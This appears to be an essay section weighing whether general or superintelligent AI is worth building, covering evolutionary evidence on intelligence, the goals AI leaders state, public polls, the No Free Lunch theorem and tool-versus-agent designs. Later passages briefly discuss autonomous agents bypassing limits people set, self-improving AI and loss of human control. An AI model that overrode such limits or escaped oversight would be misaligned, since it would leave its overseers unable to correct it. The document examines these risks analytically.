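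### Klotz's case against general intelligence

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) uses this kind of evidence to challenge the belief that general intelligence is valuable enough to justify building machines that have it. Klotz accepts that intelligence has made humans dominant, but argues that people who cite this are measuring success by technology and control over nature, which are products of intelligence, much as a cheetah judging by its own strengths would choose speed.

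Klotz proposes persistence, or how long a lineage lasts before it dies out, as a more neutral measure. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, sharks more than 400 million, and photosynthetic cyanobacteria at least 2.7 billion, all without general intelligence. Klotz also cites the 2016 mammal study as evidence that large brains can help individuals while harming their species.

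Mass extinctions test whether intelligence reliably helps animals survive, because if it does, cleverer animals should have come through them more often. The asteroid impact 66 million years ago wiped out about 76 per cent of species, including every dinosaur except the birds. Palaeontologists explain survival by small bodies, varied diets and life in burrows or water, not by brain size. The even more severe extinction 252 million years ago also favoured small, unspecialised animals.

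Klotz argues that general intelligence appears to be the only survival strategy that threatens the species using it. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop farming and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. Klotz thinks the danger comes from intelligence itself, because a species that understands nature well enough to reshape it can also disrupt it in ways it can't foresee. For example, the same knowledge of genetics might help people cure a disease or create one.

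If this is right, alignment, the effort to give machines aims that agree with human values, would not make them safe, because even a well-aligned general intelligence's power to change the world could still exceed its ability to predict the results. Klotz concludes that those who want to build such machines should have to show that the risks are manageable, but does not call for an end to AI research. If the machines might be conscious, their makers would also have duties to them like those of parents, including a duty to care whether the machines could live good lives.

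### What survives, and why

The comparison with horseshoe crabs is between a whole group of animals and a single species, humans. No living species of horseshoe crab is 450 million years old. A comparable group that includes humans would be something like the mammals, whose brains developed over more than 200 million years. Klotz also chose lineages already known to have lasted, and admits that this creates survivorship bias. Trilobites had simple nervous systems too, and they died out 252 million years ago. The long-lived lineages show that a group can last without intelligence, which few people would dispute, but they don't show that intelligence is harmful.

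Persistence also leaves out much of what people want from intelligence. Klotz lists the eradication of smallpox and the rise in average lifespan from about 30 years to over 70 among the achievements of intelligence. These benefit the people who live longer, however long our species lasts. Klotz answers that the practical case for AGI is about survival, but a treatment for arthritis would be worth having even if it had no effect on when humanity dies out.

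Intelligence may have helped some species avoid extinction. Eric Abelson studied 224 species of carnivore that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, species with relatively larger brains were much less likely to go extinct in a given period, except among the largest tenth by body size. Abelson had earlier found the opposite pattern in mammals alive today, and he suggests that human pressure now outweighs any advantage of a larger brain.

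Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022), in *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, compared 291 living mammals with 50 that went extinct between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when the climate was changing fast and human hunters were spreading. The survivors' brains were 53 per cent larger for their body size when the analysis adjusted for the broad group each species belonged to, but only 14 per cent larger when it accounted for the whole family tree. The 14 per cent figure is safer because close relatives tend to be alike in both brain size and survival.

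The evidence from the asteroid impact is more favourable to Klotz. Bertrand and colleagues scanned fossil skulls and found that the relative brain size of mammals fell over the 10 million years after the impact, because their bodies grew faster than their brains. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* adds that large brains would probably have been a handicap in the upheaval. Several groups evolved much larger brains only later, as competition increased, while many smaller-brained groups died out.

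A larger forebrain may have helped modern birds survive the end-Cretaceous mass extinction. *Bird neurocranial and body mass evolution across the end-Cretaceous mass extinction* (Torres, Norell and Clarke, 2021) describes a skull of *Ichthyornis*, a toothed bird that lived about 70 million years ago and left no descendants. It lacked the enlarged forebrain that all living birds share. The study also found no sign that small bodies explain why modern birds survived. One skull can't show that a better brain saved them. But well-preserved skulls from this period are rare, so brain size may be missing from most lists of survival factors only because few people could test it.

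No animal 66 million years ago could have known that an asteroid was coming, so the extinction doesn't show whether the kind of intelligence that might have helped is useful for survival. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Deflecting a rock 10 kilometres wide would be far harder, but humans are the only species that could try. Klotz grants that this is the most compelling objection, but replies that intelligence seems to create new dangers faster than it removes old ones.

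### Do only intelligent species endanger themselves?

Klotz credits cyanobacteria with making animal life possible by filling the air with oxygen. That change, the Great Oxidation of about 2.4 billion years ago, probably also poisoned many microbes then alive. Some geologists think the oxygen destroyed methane that had been keeping the planet warm, and so helped cause an ice age severe enough to threaten the cyanobacteria too. Microbes leave few fossils, so nobody knows how many died. The cyanobacteria survived, but their example shows that organisms with no intelligence can transform the planet in dangerous ways.

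Theoretical biologists have also built models of "evolutionary suicide", in which natural selection drives a population to extinction. Suppose that insects live on a stand of plants that can recover only while fewer than 70 per cent of the insects are greedy feeders. A greedy insect always leaves 20 per cent more offspring than a restrained one, because it gets more of the food they share. If greedy insects start as 1 per cent of the population, they pass 70 per cent after 30 generations and the plants collapse, even though greed was the better strategy for the individual at every step. Clear cases in nature are hard to document because the populations no longer exist, but the mechanism requires no intelligence. One of Klotz's own examples, the Irish elk, is similar. Its huge antlers helped males compete with one another, but may have left the species less able to cope when conditions changed.

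General intelligence is therefore probably not the only trait that can harm the species that has it. Humans differ from other species in having acquired several means of destroying themselves in about a century. Unlike the insects in the example, which can't agree to eat less, humans can also recognise such dangers and respond to them. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is now recovering.

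Klotz's further claim, that self-made dangers follow predictably from general intelligence, rests on a single case, humans. Nobody can tell from one species whether nuclear weapons resulted from intelligence itself or from the rivalry of particular states. Neanderthals are the closest thing to a second case. They had brains about as large as ours and died out about 40,000 years ago, but there is no sign that their own inventions killed them. Klotz also mentions the lack of any sign of civilisations elsewhere in the universe, which would make sense if intelligent species tended to destroy themselves, but equally if they hardly ever arose.

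### Which costs a machine would share

Most of the drawbacks of large brains that biologists have measured come from having to grow the brain inside a body. Training a large AI system takes months and a great deal of money, but its developers can then copy it in minutes. Machines have no counterpart to the long pregnancies, late weaning and small litters that explain the risk to large-brained mammals. They do use energy, although the amount depends on the hardware. Godfrey-Smith's condition also applies to them, since a flexible system is worth the extra resources only where the work varies and the system has enough information to respond correctly.

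The liability that Klotz describes could carry over too, because it comes from acting powerfully on a world one only partly understands. Good intentions don't remove it. The chemists who introduced the ozone-destroying gases around 1930 wanted a safer refrigerant, and nobody foresaw the damage. But a more intelligent system should be better at foreseeing damage, though the history of animals doesn't show whether power or foresight would grow faster. Specialised systems have the same problem, since a program that designs proteins could help someone make a toxin.

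An animal's brain evolved to benefit that animal and its relatives, whereas people would want a machine's intelligence to benefit people. Intelligence in one species has a poor record of benefiting others. Human hunting is one of the two usual explanations for the extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied, and hunting or other harvesting threatens nearly half of the 474 mammals in the study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues. Dogs and cats, however, have multiplied alongside us, largely because people wanted them to.

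## The purposes people give for building more intelligent machines

Most people who want more intelligent machines want them as a means to something else, such as cures, wealth or protection from disaster. A smaller group wants a deeper understanding of the universe, or the new minds themselves, for their own sake.

An instrumental purpose is a good reason to build more intelligent machines only if a lack of intelligence is part of what now prevents people from achieving it. Polio shows that the obstacle may be something else. Doctors have had a vaccine since 1955, but seventy years later the disease was still spreading in places where war and distrust kept vaccinators away from children, which a more intelligent chemist could have done little to change.

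### Faster medicine and science

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made one of the most detailed cases for medicine as a purpose of building more intelligent machines. *The Adolescence of Technology* describes the system he has in mind, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could work alone on a task for weeks, and could run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body but could order materials and direct experiments through a computer.

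In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that such systems could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that a small number of discoveries drive most of this progress, and that researchers often make them much later than they could have. For example, biologists first noticed the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool. A million tireless experts might spot such possibilities sooner, although Amodei accepts that experiments and clinical trials would still take time.

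Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has long described the company's plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. In a 2025 television interview, he said AI might help cure all disease within about a decade. His best evidence is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. It has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. But AlphaFold is a specialised system, so its success supports the claim that machine intelligence helps medicine more than the claim that this intelligence has to be general.

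A lack of intelligence seems to be the main obstacle to stopping some diseases. Nobody understands Alzheimer's disease well enough to stop it, so better ideas could make a large difference. But malaria kills about 600,000 people a year even though doctors know how to prevent and treat it cheaply. The worst shortages in that case are of money, clinics and bed nets. A better vaccine would still help, because health workers could protect more children with the same budget.

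### Material abundance

OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter focuses more on sharing the benefits than on describing them.

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, argued that most goods and services would become cheaper if AI and robots did the work, because labour accounts for much of their cost. The robots could also build more robots. Suppose a house costs $300,000, of which $120,000 pays for building work, $80,000 for materials and $100,000 for land. If machines did the building for almost nothing and halved the price of materials, the house would cost about $140,000. Most of that would pay for the land, whose price would rise if newly rich buyers competed for it.

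Altman saw that cheap production would not by itself make everyone better off, so he proposed an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the value of large companies and privately owned land, with the proceeds going to every adult citizen. On his account, shared abundance requires a political decision as well as intelligence. Hunger also depends on more than production. In 2024 more than 600 million people went hungry, although the world's farms produced enough food for everyone. Cheaper food would help many of them but would do less for people cut off by war.

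### Protection from other dangers

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the order in which dangerous technologies arrive matters, because a superintelligence that goes well could help us handle whatever comes later. If engineered viruses come first, we have to survive them without its help and then still face the danger from superintelligence.

Suppose that engineered viruses carry a 3 per cent risk of destroying civilisation, that superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from viruses. Building superintelligence first gives a total risk of 10 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for facing the viruses first. But if the extra time let researchers reduce the risk from superintelligence to 5 per cent, waiting would be safer, with a total risk of about 8 per cent. The argument for hurrying therefore depends on how much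 safer AI would become with more time. Bostrom has since modelled the same choice in terms of the life expectancy of people now alive.

It also depends on whether intelligence would reduce the other dangers. Countries already know how to dismantle nuclear weapons, but they don't trust one another enough to do it. Moderna's researchers settled on a Covid-19 vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genetic code, but testing and manufacturing took most of 2020. A system that could work out how to shorten the tests safely would have saved far more time than one that only sped up the design. The same system might also help someone design a virus, a kind of misuse that Amodei includes among the main risks of powerful AI.

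### Knowledge for its own sake

Some people want answers whether or not the answers are useful. When Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023, its stated aim was to understand the true nature of the universe. Aristotle similarly valued contemplation for its own sake.

A shortage of intelligence limits progress in some fields more than in others. A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and AI systems have already solved problems that mathematicians had not. Physicists often have to wait for equipment. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in 1964, but physicists confirmed it only in 2012, after building a 27-kilometre ring of magnets to look for it.

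How much people would gain also depends on what they want to know. A reliable yes or no is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a conjecture is true, but understanding why it is true requires an explanation that a human can follow, and a machine's best explanation might be too long or too strange for that.

### New minds as the goal

A few thinkers see creating intelligent machines as an end in itself. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent robots would be humanity's descendants. They would inherit our culture instead of our genes and eventually outgrow us as children outgrow their parents. Moravec also expected that people could join them by transferring their minds into machines.

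James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that life helps regulate the Earth's climate, took a similar view in *Novacene* (2019). He expected electronic beings that think about 10,000 times faster than we do. He thought humans were the first creatures to begin to understand the cosmos, and that these beings would carry that understanding further. Lovelock believed they would also need a cool planet, and so would keep plants and animals alive to help regulate its climate. This is a weak guarantee, because very intelligent machines might cool the planet with sunshades in space instead.

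Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from reward, argues that a handover to machines is inevitable. He set out the argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Humanity has no single authority that can decide what everyone will do.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
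4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power.

Governments have sometimes restrained a technology without a single authority in charge, as they did with the gases that damaged the ozone layer, so the first step doesn't rule out a lasting agreement. The fourth step is also doubtful, because the most intelligent people rarely run countries, although a much larger gap in ability, like the one between humans and chimpanzees, could have a different result.

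Even if Sutton's prediction is right, the result may not be good. He thinks people can choose to regard the machines as their offspring and take pride in them. Whether that pride would make sense depends partly on whether the machines have experiences. Bostrom imagined a future full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Machines that lacked consciousness could not enjoy those marvels, however intelligent they were.

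People also disagree about whose good counts. A person-affecting view, as defined here, counts only effects on people now alive, so future machines matter only to the extent that they help, harm or please those people. An impersonal view also counts possible future lives, so a vast number of happy machines could be worth a great deal. But such machines could live alongside humans, so valuing them does not by itself justify letting them replace us.

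### Large promises and known risks

Advocates often promise far more than they explain. The philosophy chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (in *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, edited by Flöther, Fay and Hoffmann, 2026) cites Altman, who has written of fixing the climate and discovering all of physics, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted an end to pollution, hunger and poverty. Global Policy Journal's *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* also lists water security and deep-space exploration among the possible benefits.

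The chapter mainly criticises using these promises to justify accepting known harms now. In 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, recommended investing fully in AI data centres, arguing that the world would miss its climate targets anyway and that AI might solve the problem. The chapter argues that climate change and poverty persist largely because many people and governments would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution has to work, arrive in time, cost little enough, and be morally acceptable to everyone, and there may be no such solution for a superintelligence to find.

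It is also hard to know what kind of superintelligence to hope for. A machine with every possible mental ability might solve any problem that has a solution, but according to the chapter, nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing time that its answer would come too late. A more limited machine would be easier to build, but its makers might leave out the ability that the problem requires.

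The chapter's reasons for doubting that AI will reach even human-level ability are partly out of date, because they draw on the failings of systems up to about 2024, and later systems have overcome many of them. The argument about cooperation doesn't depend on those failings, but it is too pessimistic about technology, because an invention can sometimes make cooperation easier by making the right choice cheap. For example, the price of solar panels fell by about 90 per cent in the 2010s, and many countries now install them because they save money, whatever other countries do.

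The chapter also adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that greater intelligence requires greater autonomy. On this view, a machine that solves problems we can't solve must be free to set its own goals, and might then choose goals that harm us. This seems to confuse intermediate goals with final ones. A chess program chooses its own plans during a game, but its final goal is always to win. A capable machine likewise needs freedom to choose its steps, which can itself be dangerous, but it doesn't need freedom to replace its final goal.

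The objection succeeds against promises based only on the assumption that a clever enough machine will solve a given problem. It is weaker against a claim like Amodei's about biology, because he identifies what slows research and how more intelligence would speed it up. Even there, a possible benefit does not show that any particular risk is worth taking.

### What people could lose even if all goes well

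Even if the machines work as intended, nobody misuses them, and everyone shares the wealth, people could still lose the sense that anything depends on them. In a May 2026 US survey reported in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), 64 per cent agreed that AI would undermine our sense of purpose "by replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36 per cent chose the statement that it would help us find greater purpose by freeing us from "most routine tasks". The wording may have affected the result, because losing most tasks is a larger change than losing most routine ones.

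Bostrom examined this worry in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which assumes that humanity has solved the problems of safety and government. He extended it beyond paid work. Many people exercise to stay healthy and study to become more capable. If a pill could keep them healthy and a brain implant could make them more capable, exercise and study would lose their practical purpose too.

He answers that many kinds of value would survive. People could still feel pleasure and have rich experiences, such as hearing great music. They could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they choose to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles", and thought people in a perfect world would spend their time playing games. Finally, some tasks need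 a particular person. If someone has promised to visit a friend, a robot can't keep that promise for them, even if it would be more entertaining.

Experience with games supports Bostrom. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still play chess and admire those who play it well. But chess players never believed that the world needed them to play. A medical researcher who has spent twenty years looking for a cure wants patients to recover and also wants to have helped them, and a game cannot satisfy that second wish. Bostrom's answer therefore doesn't remove the researcher's loss if a machine finds the cure first. That loss is still a poor reason to leave people ill, and a researcher who cares about the patients would presumably want them to have the machine's cure.

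The worry about losing control is harder to answer, because *Deep Utopia* assumes a good outcome and does not explain how to reach or keep one. Amodei warns that even a peaceful population of AI "geniuses" could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands. The quickest route to the benefits may be AI systems that can design their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says such systems could do enormous good in science and healthcare but might also increase the risk of humans losing control.

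Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, argues that a true superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly even if it were willing to obey. Similarly, a patient who knows no medicine can tell a surgeon to do whatever is best, but can't give useful orders during the operation. People who relied on machines for every important decision could likewise have the right to overrule them but lack the knowledge to do it well.

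Some people already notice a small version of this in themselves. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, users of its Claude models in 159 countries described their hopes and fears to an AI interviewer. One Israeli lawyer saved time by having AI review contracts but worried about losing the ability to read them without help. Anthropic found that the same person often felt both hope and alarm.

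### What people want

AI researchers have shown more interest in useful systems than in AGI itself. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Asked to choose between two priorities, 77 per cent chose designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23 per cent chose pursuing AGI directly. But 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until full safety and control mechanisms were in place. The survey also found that 76 per cent thought scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce AGI. Some of them may have rejected pursuing AGI directly because they expected it to fail, not because they objected to the goal.

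The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of today's neural networks, were among the first to sign, and more than 100,000 people have joined them. The statement opposes one way of pursuing these purposes but does not reject the purposes, since it accepts that "innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity".

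The institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults, carried out between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In the poll, 64 per cent thought developers should not create superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe and controllable, or should never create it. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI if it were safe and people who would never accept it, so it does not show how many object to the goal itself.

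A year later, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, gave a similar figure for a different question. Of 2,140 US adults surveyed between 24 and 28 September 2026, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About half said the same of promoting innovation.

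People are more enthusiastic about particular benefits. For the first Public Record survey, Anthropic (2026) commissioned the polling company YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 or over in November and December 2025. They chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17:

| Hope | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's | 48% |
| Helping people with disabilities | 36% |
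| Making technological progress | 23% |
| Making life easier in general | 23% |

Medicine was the most popular of the purposes that AI companies give. Therapy and relief from loneliness came last. The question did not specify what kind of system should find the cures, so someone who chose curing cancer might be just as happy with a specialised program.

When the same people rated 20 possible harms, 64 per cent were concerned about job losses and 56 per cent about people becoming unable to think for themselves. These percentages are not comparable with those for hopes, because respondents could choose only three hopes but could express concern about every harm. Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops. Even for tasks they thought AI did well, such as research, nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work.

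### What people expect

People can want a cure without expecting one, and they can expect changes they don't want. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of US adults with those of Anthropic's staff. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an online panel between 11 and 23 August 2026, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll between 9 and 12 August.

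| Expectation for 2030 | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current job | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover | 28% among workers | 75% |
| Growth of the US economy implied by the median person's answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

Anthropic calculated the growth figures by putting each person's answers about AI into an economic model, so the figures are not direct forecasts. The question about discoveries concerned what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used AI in that way.

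Both groups described what AI could already do in similar terms, so the gap is mostly in what they expect it to do in the future. Anthropic's staff use the newest systems every day and may see progress sooner than other people. They also chose to work at a company whose plans assume rapid progress, which could make them too optimistic. The public's expectations may be rising too. When Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery had risen from 39 to 44 per cent.

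In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. In October 2026, the news site Axios and the polling company CivicScience surveyed more than 7,300 US adults and scored their overall attitude to AI at 42 out of 100, which is slightly negative. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that respondents expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs.

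## Arguments for one general agent and for narrower systems

The arguments for making AI systems general differ from the arguments for letting them act on their own, and someone who wants machines to help cure diseases may doubt that they need to do either. For example, the two standard drugs for Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, date from the 1960s and 1970s, often cause side effects, and work less well once the infection is chronic. To find a better drug, researchers have to choose a part of the parasite to attack, design molecules that attack it, and test whether they are safe and effective. One system could help at every stage, or separate systems could each handle one. Either way, the systems could just advise scientists, or they could order materials and run experiments themselves.

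### One system or many

Building one general system may cost less than building many narrow ones, because what it learns in one field can be useful in others. Suppose a general system costs 1,000 units to build and 1 unit to adapt to each field, while each specialised system costs 20 units. The general system is cheaper for anyone who needs to cover 53 fields or more. A laboratory that works only on Chagas disease would do better with a specialised system, unless it can rent a general one that somebody else has already paid for.

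Energy use can affect the choice between one general agent and narrower systems. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that using AI models now takes more energy than training them. They propose replacing the single large model with a "society" of small ones, each better than any human in its own field. They expect each answer to take far less energy because only the models relevant to the question would run. The saving may be smaller in practice, because some large models already use only part of their network for each input.

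Many problems also cross fields. A molecule that kills the parasite is no use if it damages the liver or costs too much to make. In Belova and colleagues' design, a small general model splits up a question about a new drug, sends the parts to specialists in law and biochemistry, and combines their answers. This should work well when it is clear which specialists a question needs. It may work less well when the useful idea is a connection that nobody thought to ask about. Researchers once noticed, for example, that the Chagas parasite depends on a substance that fungi also need, so they tried antifungal drugs against it. (In trials, the drugs suppressed the parasite but failed to cure most patients.)

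Training in several fields may also affect how a system represents the world. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) cites earlier work in which selection for a single task favoured inaccurate representations of the world, while selection for many tasks favoured accurate ones. Dalla Riva also proves a related result for language models. To get the best possible score in training, a model needs to distinguish two situations only if some of the training text does. The simplest model with that score treats any two situations as the same if the training text doesn't distinguish them.

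A program that learns only which molecules kill the parasite is therefore not trained to distinguish a harmless molecule from one that damages the liver, and it will fail when a doctor needs that distinction. Dalla Riva tested the theory on a very small model. The theory supports training a system on everything its work requires, which may be a small part of what it could be trained on.

The hardest problem with relying on specialized systems is deciding in advance which ones to build. In 2018, nobody could have known to build one for Covid-19. A general system kept in reserve can start on a problem that nobody expected. But it could also help people choose and build specialized systems, which would then do most of the work. If a collection of these systems could do everything people wanted, including learning new tasks, there would be little reason to prefer a single system except cost and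 convenience.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Critics of generality often appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem. In the form that David Wolpert proved for machine learning in the 1990s, it is

$$\mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, A) = \mathbb{E}(\Phi \mid d, B)$$

where

- $A$ and $B$ are any two learning methods;
- $d$ is the data they learn from;
- $\Phi$ is the error they make on cases outside that data, such as the share of wrong answers;
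- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over every possible rule that connects cases to answers, with all rules equally likely beforehand.

Suppose a laboratory has tested many molecules to see whether they kill a parasite, and has two left to test. There are four possibilities: both work, only the first works, only the second works, or neither does. Whatever a program predicts, it will be right about both molecules in one case, wrong about both in another, and right about just one in the remaining two. Its accuracy averaged over the four cases is 50 per cent, however it uses the earlier results. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives a general version of this count, in which all methods have any given level of error in the same number of possible situations.

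Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to argue against definitions of general intelligence that cover every computable task. They add that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. These are good objections to the idea of a machine that is best at everything, but the theorem gives specialists no advantage either. If every pattern of results were equally likely, a program built for Chagas disease would do no better than chance on untested molecules. All learning requires assumptions about the world, so the choice between general and narrow systems depends on whether different fields need different assumptions.

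Real problems are not a random sample of the possible ones. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint consider search problems, such as finding the best dose of a drug. They state that all search methods do equally well on average over a set of equally likely problems if, and only if, the set contains every shuffled version of each problem. If a drug works best at a medium dose and its effect fades gradually on either side, one shuffled version would have it work at the second and ninth doses and fail at all those between. Real drugs rarely behave like that, so a method that relies on similar doses having similar effects has an advantage. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

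Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a mathematical tool, and agrees that nobody has to believe it. But he warns that knowing the world has structure does not show which method to use. A method does well only if it suits the problems people give it. A defender of generality therefore needs evidence that one method suits many fields.

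Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, provide some evidence that one type of network can learn in very different fields. They trained networks designed to recognise images on tables of unrelated data, such as airline delays, rearranged as pictures. The networks still learned real patterns, well enough for the researchers to prove limits on their errors with new data. Goldblum and colleagues' explanation is that short programs can reproduce much of the data in very different fields, and neural networks are biased towards simple patterns. Even untrained language models with random weights assigned higher probabilities to simpler sequences of numbers.

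This helps explain why one network design, the transformer, has replaced many separate methods for handling text, images and speech. But only direct comparisons can show whether one trained system will beat a specialist in each field.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that humans, the usual example of general intelligence, are general. We evolved to do what survival required, such as walking and planning, and we are poor at much else. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a computer program can easily beat him. They argue that we call him good at chess only because we compare him with other people.

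They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as an alternative to AGI. A system with this ability could learn to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure success by how quickly the system learns. They expect specialisation to help because training on unrelated tasks can make a system worse at each of them, a problem known as negative transfer. Their main example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes so well partly because its designers built it only for that task.

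Yann LeCun, a co-author of the paper, had also made this argument in public. Demis Hassabis replied in December 2025 that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said the human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

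Both sides can be right, because Hassabis is describing what people could do with unlimited time and resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what people can do within real limits. For example, a person with unlimited time and paper could carry out every step of a chess program by hand and beat Carlsen, but in an ordinary game they would run out of time before making their first move. Whether to call humans "general" is therefore mostly a dispute about words.

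Goldfeder and colleagues reply to this charge that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field. Researchers who take humans as the model of generality may try to imitate them and neglect valuable tasks that no human can do. That worry is reasonable, but if general intelligence includes the ability to learn new tasks, the superhuman adaptable intelligence they propose is a very strong form of it rather than an alternative to it.

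In practice, the two sides disagree about whether one system should have many skills or separate systems should each learn a few. Even this difference can be small. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models send different inputs to different parts of their network, and they count this as specialisation. One could equally call such a model a general system with specialised parts.

### Why tools tend to become agents

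In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which proposes a route the driver can ignore. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete such tools. People are slow and expensive, so a company whose staff approve every step will fall behind one that lets its system act. Agents can also learn more from the same number of observations, because they choose what to observe next.

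Suppose a drug works at every dose above some threshold, and there are 1,000 possible doses. A system that chooses each test based on the previous result can start in the middle and rule out half of the remaining doses each time, so it needs only ten tests to find the threshold. A system that has to learn from doses tested in random order would typically need hundreds.

However, a tool could recommend each of the ten tests and a scientist could run them. The remaining argument is Gwern's point about speed, and its strength depends on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose that a project has 1,000 steps and that a person needs ten minutes to approve each one. If each step takes one minute of computing, approval lengthens the project from about 17 hours to 183. If each step is a laboratory test that takes a day, approval adds less than 1 per cent. Agency is therefore most useful in work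 such as programming or trading, where no slow physical work has to happen between steps.

Competition can make people adopt agents even where the gain is small. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that competition between companies for profit and between countries for military advantage favours more autonomous systems. Each competitor may accept a danger that all of them would prefer to avoid.

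### Proposals to limit agency

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divide systems into five levels according to how much control people give up:

| Level | What the model decides | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | What happens on each path |
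| Tool call | Which tool to use and what to give it | Which tools it may use and what they do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including what new code to write and run | Nothing once it starts |

Mitchell and colleagues examined how 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, change as autonomy increases. More autonomous systems can help more with less instruction, but their errors build up over many steps, and they can bypass limits people have set. Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many likely harms, so they prefer systems that leave people some control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

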